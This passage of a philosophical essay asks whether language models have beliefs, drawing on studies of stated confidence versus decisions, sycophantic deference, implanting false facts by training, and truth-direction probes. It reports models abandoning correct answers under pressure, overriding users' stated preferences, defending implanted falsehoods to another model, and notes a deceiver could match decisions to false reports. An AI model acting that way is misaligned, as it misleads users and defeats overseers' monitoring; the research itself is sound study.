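Suppose α is 1 and β is 2 for the question of whether to screen. If *z* is 0.6, the odds of disease are 1.5 and their logarithm is about 0.41. The right-hand side is then 1 + 2 × 0.41, or about 1.81, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 that the model outputs yes. If *z* is 0.2, the right-hand side is about −1.77 and the probability is about 0.15. The model is equally likely to output yes or no when the right-hand side is zero, which requires logit(*z*) to be −0.5, so the threshold for *z* is about 0.38. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt. If α were 5 and β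 were 10, the threshold would still be 0.38, but the model would almost always output yes at 0.6 and no at 0.2.

When the question lets the model choose the standard, the threshold also gives some indication of the model's goal. An agent that screens at a threshold of 38% behaves as if a missed case were about 1.6 times as bad as a needless test. In the twelve questions that specify a threshold, a bet or a cost, the prompt supplies the goal, so the study mostly tests the belief part of belief-and-intention explanations.

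The formula is deliberately rigid, because with enough freedom in how *z* relates to the answers, a single number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder therefore require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief in the disease always makes screening more likely. Wilder explains in a blog post that any behaviour looks rational if we may attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so talk about beliefs is useful only if we hold it to some standard of what a rational agent would do.

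### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. On cases kept out of the training set, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering 1.

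Highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to shift from no towards yes as *z* rose, but only loosely, while the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed value of *z*. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions, and neither did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve.

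A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in estimating α and β. For this, Smolin and Wilder used a version of the formula in which α and β are the same for all thresholds, bets and costs:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β · [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the question implies. They fitted it to two of the three kinds of question and predicted the third, for instance bets from thresholds and costs. They also fitted it to two domains and predicted the remaining one, and then tried a new kind of question and a new domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were considerably worse than before.

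For the best models, *z* could mostly be found by asking one question, "what is the probability?" The answer recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.88, the figure would be 0.38/0.40, or 95%, because guessing gives 0.50. For weak models, the stated probability predicted choices much less well, and those choices could depend on whether the question mentioned a bet.

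Smolin and Wilder also tested whether *z* captures all of the model's information about the disease. Suppose two patients have the same *z*, but the model recommends screening only one of them. If *z* captures all of that information, the patient recommended for screening should be no more likely to have the disease than the other. Highly capable models came close to this ideal, with an average relative departure below 5%.

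These results are good evidence that strong models are coherent enough for belief talk to predict their choices in simple decisions. They are weaker evidence that a belief explains any particular choice, because the study predicts answers and never intervenes on a belief. All sixteen answers about a patient depend on the same profile. If the model gives an old patient with diabetes a high probability and also recommends screening, the recommendation may depend on the probability estimate, or the two may be separate responses to age and diabetes. Success with unfamiliar thresholds and bets makes separate responses less plausible, since they would have to agree at every threshold. To rule them out, an experimenter would have to change the estimate but not the profile and see whether the recommendation changed. Smolin and Wilder found that the estimate depends partly on the reasoning the model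 has just written, so it can vary while the profile stays the same.

### Thermostats, spreadsheets and lookup tables

Frankish reports that Dennett restricts belief attributions in two ways. We should take the intentional stance only if it gives us predictions that we could not feasibly get from another stance, and we should not attribute more specific beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat does not meet the first condition, though it may seem to have beliefs if predictability is enough for belief, because anyone who knows what it is for can predict it just as well from the design stance. It also cannot distinguish a room from a fish tank, so Dennett thinks it believes, at most, that something is too something.

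The same problem for Smolin and Wilder's test arises with a spreadsheet that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure, then applies whatever threshold or odds the question gives. One hidden number would predict all its answers perfectly, yet few people would say that the spreadsheet believes the patient is ill. Dennett's restrictions exclude this case too, because the spreadsheet's formula already gives every answer. Nobody has a comparable formula for a language model. But then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on what other ways we have of predicting it. A model could lose its beliefs without changing, because researchers had learned another way to predict it. Interpretationists can avoid this by asking how hard the rival predictions are in principle. Lederman and Mahowald expect accounts of a network's workings to remain as impractical for everyday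 prediction as atomic physics is for predicting whether a friend wants coffee.

The lookup table is a more serious problem for this view. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some length. Each time the user types something, it finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would answer as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up its replies.

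A definition of belief should give the right answer even about imaginary cases, so it isn't enough for an interpretationist to object that nobody could build the machine. Even if only ten words could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10^100 conversations of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that if the machine lacks intelligence, this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That is hard to accept if the machine's behaviour is the same as an intelligent person's.

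Lederman and Mahowald consider the chatbot ELIZA, a simpler program than Block's machine. They deny that ELIZA has beliefs, because describing it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better than attributing beliefs to it does. This argument does not apply to Block's machine, which makes no mistakes that would reveal its table. Consulting the table would predict the machine's behaviour no more accurately than attributing beliefs to it, and would be far less practical. By the standards of accuracy, range and ease, the machine therefore has beliefs. An interpretationist must either accept this or add a requirement about internal processing.

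Suppose someone asks Block's machine for the capital of Australia and then for the best city in which to see the country's parliament. It answers "Canberra" both times, as we would have predicted by attributing to it the belief that Canberra is the capital. Yet the two answers are separate entries in its table. We could change the first to "Sydney" without affecting the second, and no single change would alter both. The attribution is therefore not causally faithful, if that requires a belief that both answers depend on. A language model probably doesn't work this way, because it has far too few weights to store so many conversations, but the example shows that even perfect prediction would not guarantee that an explanation cited the cause.

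### Two interpretations that predict equally well

Interpretationists also have to say what happens when two sets of beliefs predict the same behaviour. Some of these ties are harmless. Davidson compares them to temperature scales, where 32° Fahrenheit and 0° Celsius are the same temperature. Smolin and Wilder's formula allows this kind of tie. Suppose we replace *z* with a number *w* whose logit is twice as large, and halve β to compensate. A *z* of 0.6 becomes a *w* of about 0.69, but the probability that the model recommends screening is still 0.86. An interpreter using *z* would call the model 60% confident and one using *w* would call it 69% confident, but both would always make the same predictions about its decisions. Smolin and Wilder choose between the scales by requiring *z* to match, on average, the probability the model states.

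Frankish describes a similar tie between two accounts of what ChatGPT's beliefs are about. We can say that ChatGPT believes Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or that it believes the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is useful for giving truthful answers. Frankish suspects that both accounts would predict the same replies, and regards them as two ways of stating the same thing.

Dennett thinks the temperature comparison makes the problem look too easy. He imagines that Brown and Jones interpret Ella differently. Both predict her well over the years, and each dismisses his failures as noise. Brown then predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts she will not. If Brown is right, this does not show that his interpretation is correct overall, because Jones may have been right in just as many of their other disagreements. Dennett holds that there may be no further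 fact about what Ella really believed. Brown could then explain her decision by beliefs that Jones denies she had, and neither would be mistaken.

This does not make all interpretations equally good. Dennett says that we can refute one by forcing its defender into ever more far-fetched additions, such as the claim that a woman thought a gun was unloaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short computer program could translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude many contrived interpretations, though two simple ones could still tie. Dennett's kind of tie has to survive all the evidence, including answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, so two explanations that merely fit the same transcript are not yet tied in his sense.

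### The Sydney reply

On this reading, we explain why the chatbot agreed about Sydney by finding which attribution best predicts what it does elsewhere, particularly later in the same conversation. Suppose that, after it has agreed, we offer it a bet that wins two points if the capital is Canberra and loses one otherwise, and ask it where a tourist should go to see the national parliament. If the chatbot now sincerely believes that the capital is Sydney, it should decline the bet and send the tourist to Sydney. If it only wants to please, it should go back to treating Canberra as the capital whenever the user's approval is not at stake.

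A single hidden number would fit the people-pleaser's behaviour badly, because its answers to the user would suggest little confidence in Canberra and its private bets would suggest a lot. Adding a second number for how strongly it leans towards the user's opinion should noticeably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder found almost no benefit from a second number, but their questions did not include a user pressing an opinion, so a wish to please would have had little chance to affect the answers. Shapira and colleagues found that models defer about as much when the user cannot see the answer, which is more direct evidence against such a wish.

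Frankish would resist the people-pleasing explanation for another reason. Under the intentional stance, we attribute the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks language models have no needs that pleasing us could serve. On this view, they have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play what Frankish calls the chat game by producing replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, and so informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Frankish claims that attributing this one desire gives us all the predictive power we can get. Sycophancy is a difficult case for that claim, because a player who believed the capital was Canberra and was trying to be truthful would have said so. If a chatbot regularly abandons correct answers under pressure, attributing a wish to please may predict its behaviour better, and by Dennett's own standard that would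 be a reason to attribute the wish.

Interpretationists would judge the likely-text explanation by the same standard. "It tends to agree when users insist" is easy to apply and predicts the reply about Sydney, but it doesn't predict the answers about the bet or the tourist. If the chatbot's answers to such questions are consistent, attributing the belief is justified because it predicts them. If they are inconsistent, interpretationists can still hold that the chatbot has beliefs, so long as most of its behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and desires. The reply about Sydney might then be like a person's slip of the tongue, which none of their beliefs or desires explains.

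## Belief as a pattern of tendencies

On the dispositional reading, to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies to act, speak and infer. Similarly, to be hot-tempered is to tend to flare up at small provocations and stay angry after a quarrel. Something in the brain causes those tendencies, but the temper consists only of the tendencies. This reading lets us check one belief at a time, whereas interpretationists look for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of everything a system does.

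Schwitzgebel (2000) develops this idea in detail in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. People associate each belief with a cluster of tendencies, which he calls its stereotype. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and to feel surprised if it is. She has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter, though no single tendency is necessary or sufficient.

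These tendencies hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know that his fridge is full of beer but deny it to a guest because he doesn't want to share. Schwitzgebel treats this as an excused deviation, which does not count against the belief. No rule separates excused deviations from the rest, but excused ones usually occur in a narrow range of circumstances. Once the guest leaves, Joe again acts like someone who believes he has beer. If he had no such motive for denying it, we would expect him to deviate in other ways too, perhaps by going out to buy beer.

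### Between believing and not believing

Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks it is wrong to say either that she believes her son smokes or that she doesn't. She is in between, and once we have described her tendencies, there is nothing left to find out about what she "really" believes.

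This is different from being 50% confident. Someone waiting for a coin to land is unsure the whole time, whereas Geraldine is quite sure of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others. We could say instead that her belief changes with the situation, but then it is hard to say what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son.

The right description of what someone believes sometimes depends on why we are asking. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses words like *anarquista* as masculine when talking about a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to predict which side she would take in a debate about grammar, but we shouldn't if we want to predict whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid.

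Ellen and Geraldine show that a sincere statement does not guarantee a belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) applies the same analysis to people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often act as if they were not.

An interpretationist might instead say that Geraldine has a hidden belief that her son smokes and a wish not to face it, if that best predicted her behaviour. Schwitzgebel's stereotypes also include tendencies that rationality does not require, such as feeling disappointed when the beer is gone.

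### Must a believer feel anything?

*AI Wellbeing* distinguishes two versions of the dispositional reading. The narrow version counts only tendencies to behave and to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for instance, holds that believing something is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. The wide version, which Schwitzgebel defends, also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences. On this version, a system with no conscious experiences could be an in-between believer at best.

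*AI Wellbeing* favours the narrow version, because we could plausibly tell that intelligent aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel would answer that we also care about what believers feel. If somebody avoided plaid dungarees and called them hideous, but secretly felt delighted whenever she saw a pair, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous. The disagreement matters less when we are explaining what a chatbot wrote, because a feeling that made no difference to the text would not help to explain it.

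Schwitzgebel makes room for such explanations in a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, by introducing "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, which requires no experiences. A language model would believe* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if, roughly:

- it consistently says so when asked directly;
- it often relies on this in other answers, such as where to see the national parliament;
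- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it draws the obvious conclusions when it combines this with its other beliefs*;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions, except perhaps for common knowledge such as the capital of France. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt.

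Newer models answer more consistently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were repeatedly asked the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models further trained on a narrow task often did, even on topics such as AI safety. However, repeating a question tests only whether a model's direct answers are stable. A model could pass even if those answers had no bearing on its other outputs.

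### Belief and acceptance

A defence lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial while privately doubting that he is. Philosophers call this acceptance, an idea Friedman and Duede take from Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. Acceptance depends on the practical situation, so the lawyer may stop treating her client as innocent when he asks to borrow money. Belief should stay the same across such situations and change with the evidence.

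This suggests a test in which we vary the stakes and the evidence separately. A chatbot believes that Canberra is Australia's capital if it treats the city as the capital in every task until it reads a trustworthy report that the capital has moved. If it treats Canberra as the capital only while a particular task calls for it, it merely accepts the claim.

The test has to allow for the fact that stakes can change what a believer does without changing the belief. Suppose a chatbot is 80% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital and can answer or abstain. If a right answer wins one point and a wrong one loses one, answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, answering loses one point on average, since 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1. A chatbot that answers in the first case and abstains in the second may therefore have the same belief in both. Its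 choices at different stakes are evidence of acceptance only if no single level of confidence can explain them all.

Some models do not respond to stakes even when they should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state accurately how uncertain they were, but acted as though there were almost no penalty for mistakes, even when the penalty was severe. In the example above, such a model would say it was 80% sure and still answer when a mistake would lose it nine points. Acceptance does not explain this, because acceptance should be especially sensitive to stakes. The model has only some of the tendencies that go with being 80% confident.

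### When stated confidence and choices disagree

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models bet in line with their beliefs. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would reach a certain revenue, and measured the probability each model assigned to the event. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to place a bet. A model that assigns an event a 60% probability should bet on it if the market's probability is 45%, and against it if the market's probability is 75%.

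None of the seven models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet on the right side more than 79% of the time under any version of the test. The GPT models often got most of their bets wrong. Most models could bet correctly on simple gambles such as a fair coin toss, so their failures were not generally due to poor arithmetic.

The market's probability was new evidence, though, so a sensible forecaster might have changed her mind on seeing it. This could explain a small bet or no bet, but it does not easily explain a bet on the wrong side. Someone who moves from 60% towards the market's 45% should still prefer to bet on the event until she reaches 45%. A model that adopted the market's figure outright would have no reason to prefer either side, so its bets might look random. But the models mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed how the models were told to value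 their winnings. Their betting therefore followed a fairly steady pattern, which often conflicted with their stated probabilities.

Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models do better. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: diagnosing heart disease and diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and of crying in children. In one conversation, they asked the model for the probability of a condition. In another, they gave it the same evidence, and it had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not make its decision fit a number it had just written.

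Their first test was whether the stated probability reflected all the information the model had. If it did, patients given the same probability should be equally likely to be ill whichever decision the model makes, as with Smolin and Wilder's hidden number. If they are not, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probability left out. This test does not depend on how the model weighs missing a sick patient against alarming a healthy one.

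All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, counting GPT-5 twice because Yamin and colleagues ran it with both minimal and extensive reasoning. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama, but by only about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

The second test was whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six, the evidence was too weak to show a clear shift, and in one, Llama on fever, the decisions violated the expected pattern. Strong models therefore come fairly close to acting on their stated beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder found that wording a decision as a threshold, a bet or a cost made little difference to their strongest model. Yamin and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not rule out deception,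 since a sophisticated deceiver could make its decisions match its false reports.

A mismatch may also come from a model's goals rather than its beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and others, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. Suppose the user says that missing a sick patient is no worse than a false alarm, but the model acts as though it were much worse. It may then diagnose illness in a patient it considers only 30% likely to be ill. Someone who assumed the model had adopted the user's preferences would think it was being inconsistent, although its choice is consistent with its belief and its own preferences.

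### How deeply models hold implanted facts

Experimenters can also give a model a new belief and see how many of the related tendencies the model acquires. Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Their related tasks covered much of the pattern. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when writing code for a smart oven, and should allow for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the beliefs, they told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim only in their prompt often gave in under these challenges, while models trained on it usually kept to it. Some of the trained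 models tried to persuade the opposing model that the claim was true.

A model that Slocum and colleagues had told to *pretend* that a claim was true also answered direct questions as if it believed the claim, but did poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. We would expect this of acceptance. The trained models' firmness is harder to interpret, because belief is supposed to respond to evidence, including news that your training was unreliable. A model that defends 450°F against every argument has a stable tendency, but it responds to evidence more like a dogmatist than a careful believer.

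Some of the trained models were in between. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How a model learns a claim also affects which tendencies it acquires. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used the claim much less when it was only indirectly relevant. Someone who asked only direct questions would have thought the two kinds of model believed the claim about equally.

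*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes similar tests in which the prompt stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The experimenters then asked for an itinerary for visiting Canada's capital and for the city's elevation. They counted a model as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt was its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. After training on 100 other claims, a model did so 65% of the time with claims it had never seen, and after training on 10,000, 86% of the time. But these trained models resisted two rounds of objections less well than models trained on the particular claim.

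Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, training probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes succeeded with most of the implanted claims but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that this success need not indicate disbelief, since a probe might be detecting some quirk of the invented documents. On the dispositional reading, an internal difference could matter only if it led to a difference in the model's tendencies.

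### Does a tendency explain anything?

Molière mocked doctors who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The dispositional reading is open to the same objection. If believing that Canberra is the capital consists partly in tending to say so, then "it said Canberra because it believed that Canberra is the capital" seems to mean only that the model said what it tends to say. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts Schwitzgebel's account with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with something that causes the pattern of tendencies. It may seem that only a deep account identifies a possible cause of the answer.

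Schwitzgebel replies that we often explain things by tendencies, as when we say a glass broke because it was fragile. Such explanations are informative. Even from Molière's doctor, we learn that the opium put the patient to sleep, not the warm milk he drank with it. We learn more from an explanation that cites a belief, because the pattern extends far beyond the output we are explaining. If the chatbot said Canberra because it believed Canberra is the capital, it should also send tourists there to see parliament, which we would have no reason to expect if it had made a lucky guess.

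The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a fuller reply, which they call program explanation. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. Particular molecules, rather than the temperature, struck the glass and broke it. But the temperature ensured that some molecules would hit the glass hard enough, so the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had been elsewhere. Someone who knew only which molecules broke the glass would not know this. Likewise, particular activations produce the word "Canberra", but a chatbot with the belief would have produced it through other activations if the user had asked in French.

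This is a good defence of "because", but it gives the word a weaker meaning than Davidson would want. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, also has the whole pattern, and the pattern guarantees that a suitable entry exists for each question about Australia's capital. A program explanation can therefore be correct even when no single state produces the different answers. We also can't tell from the pattern which of several beliefs was operative. A chatbot can have all the tendencies that go with believing the user is a beginner and still leave out technical details only because of a word limit.

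### Scoring the Sydney reply by degree

According to the people-pleasing explanation, the chatbot believed all along that the capital is Canberra. On the dispositional reading, its false reply may then be an excused deviation, like Joe's denial that he has any beer. If so, the chatbot should deviate only with the user who insisted. To score the belief claim by degree, we can continue the conversation a hundred times from just after the reply about Sydney, with a different person offering the bet on Canberra and asking where a tourist should go to see parliament. If the chatbot sends the tourist to Canberra in 95 runs and almost always takes the bet, the claim that it still believed Canberra was the capital scores highly.

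If the chatbot sends the tourist to each city about half the time, and bets on Canberra but writes a travel guide that calls Sydney the capital, it is somewhere between believing that Canberra is the capital and believing that Sydney is. Explaining its answer as either sincere error or people-pleasing means attributing a definite belief to it, so each explanation is at best half right. How we weigh the tendencies depends on what we need to know. A travel company would care most about where the chatbot sends the tourist, and a teacher about its direct answer.

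An excuse also requires a motive, and Joe has one because he wants to keep his beer. We have other evidence that he is stingy. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested deferred about as much without an audience, which casts doubt on whether chatbots have a corresponding wish to please. If the chatbot had no such wish, its reply about Sydney counts against its believing that Canberra is the capital.

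Perhaps it wasn't very sure about Canberra. Pal and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by telling models that their answers were wrong and checking whether they kept the answers they were more confident in. A score of 1 means greater confidence always went with keeping the answer more often, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44, so giving way is better evidence of doubt in GPT-4o than in Gemini. The score can also depend on how confidence is measured. On one set of factual questions, a small Llama model scored 0.64 when the researchers measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and counting the answers, but −0.89 when they used the probabilities of its tokens.

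Low confidence is also different from matching only part of the pattern. An unsure chatbot would hedge, or turn down even-odds bets on either city. One that firmly says Canberra in a fresh conversation, and just as firmly says Sydney after an objection, might accept a bet on Canberra before the objection and a bet on Sydney after it.

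## Belief and intention as states inside the network

On the inner-state reading, a belief is a state inside the network that represents a claim, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and helps cause the output. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view of people. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) summarises his view as the claim that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that causally guide action. A model's tendencies are evidence of its beliefs but are not the beliefs themselves. Block's imaginary machine has the right tendencies but no single state that produces them, so on this reading it lacks the belief.

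According to Chalmers, a network's weights would hold standing beliefs, which a system has even while they are inactive, and its activations would hold the judgments active at a given moment. Experimenters mostly study activations because these show what was active while the model produced a particular output.

According to Millière and Buckner, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information to guide what it does, and the state can be wrong. A frog has nerve cells that fire at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cells represented whatever sets them off, they would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore hold that what a state represents depends on what it has the function of detecting. Evolution settles that function for the frog's cells, and training might settle it for a network's states.

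### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a state should meet to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy. Where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state should mostly match the facts.
- Coherence. It should respect logic and paraphrase. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup".
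- Uniformity. The same method of decoding it should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use. The model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Some researchers look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour is good enough evidence. A bet, for example, may not reveal what a model believes, because the model can't collect the winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder have since found that strong models bet much as their stated probabilities predict, so behaviour is better evidence than it seemed in 2024. Looking inside still has an advantage, because experimenters can record every activation, change any of them, and restart from exactly the same state.

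Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a state inside the network is a belief, because researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which most people in the West believe. A state that tracked what most Westerners believe would therefore look as accurate as one that tracked the truth. Researchers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 100%. However, Herrmann and Levinstein think a state tracking what most Westerners believe could pass this sort of test too.

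### The search for a truth direction

Researchers have mostly looked for belief-like states by probing for a "truth direction". At each layer of the network, a token's activations are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Experimenters feed the model many true and false statements, record the point for the last token of each, and look for a direction in which the true statements lie further along than the false ones. A linear probe computes

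score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is another list that specifies the direction, and *b* is a constant. To get *w* · *h*, we multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add up the results. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the statement as true.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that accurately classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false, but their statements included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. This happened even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Burns and colleagues' coherence-based method was also unreliable with negations.

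Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark went further by changing a model's activations. They found their direction by comparing the average activations for true statements with the average for false ones. They then asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and measured how moving the activations along this direction changed the probabilities of the words "True" and "False". According to Friedman and Duede, such interventions can make a model treat a true statement as false or a false one as true. But Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction could differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones, which counts against uniformity.

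Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the trouble with negation by finding two directions. Along the general direction, which we can call *g*, true statements lie further than false ones whether or not they contain "not". Along the other, *p*, the order reverses when the statement is negated. Going from a false statement to a true one therefore shifts the activations by roughly *g* + *p* if both are affirmative, and by *g* − *p* if both are negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will tend to learn the direction *g* + *p*. On negated statements, the difference between its scores for true and false is then

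(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = *g* · *g* − *p* · *p*,

which is the squared length of *g* minus the squared length of *p*. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing, and if *p* is longer, it gets negated statements backwards. A probe that responds to *g* but not to *p* avoids the problem. Bürger and colleagues found the same two dimensions with sentences joined by "and" or "or", with sentences in German, and in several families of models.

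Later work makes truth directions look less universal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that they depend heavily on which layer is probed. Probes on early layers seem to pick up surface features of the wording, and they generalise poorly. Instructing the model to assess whether a statement is correct also changes the directions, and can help probes generalise to factual recall tasks. Part of what a probe detects may therefore be a judgment the model makes only when asked.

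A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. This is a particular worry with plausible falsehoods, such as claims people believed in an earlier era.

### Why use is the hardest condition to show

Testing whether a network uses information about grammar is fairly easy, because a singular or plural subject determines the form of the verb. Board games also allow a clear test, because the rules determine which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7%. When experimenters changed the activations to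 flip a square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

No such rules determine what a model should do with a belief, because that depends on its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave quite differently. They suggest shifting a belief and checking whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it. If we shift "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day. Marks and Tegmark's intervention is a weaker test, because they asked the model only whether the statement was true. The intervention could have made the word "False" more likely without affecting anything else the model would do with the statement.

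A direction can also meet one condition well and another badly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) identified a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. When the experimenters pushed the activations along each, most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, but the general one made it less truthful. They conclude that a general direction may be good enough for monitoring a model but not for controlling it. This is a problem for the hope that a single state will meet all four conditions, because the most uniform candidate did poorly on use.

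Sometimes a model represents information but doesn't use it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several of the pretrained models did not use this information when asked whether the statements were true. Post-training corrected their answers. Exchanging activations between the two versions showed that, from the middle layers onwards, the correction depended on activations at the tokens after the statement, where the network uses the statement to produce an answer.

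Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the same kinds of models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the models worse at telling them apart.

On the inner-state reading, a state that never affects the output is not a belief, however accurate it is. But a state that has no effect when a pretrained model answers a true-or-false question might still affect how the model continues a story. Experimenters would have to try many tasks to show that a state never affects the output.

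### Planning a rhyme

Intentions are easier to test than beliefs in one respect. A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas an intention specifies a result to bring about. If a model intends to end a line with a certain word, changing that intention should change the word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". When they changed the planned word inside the network, the model wrote a different line.

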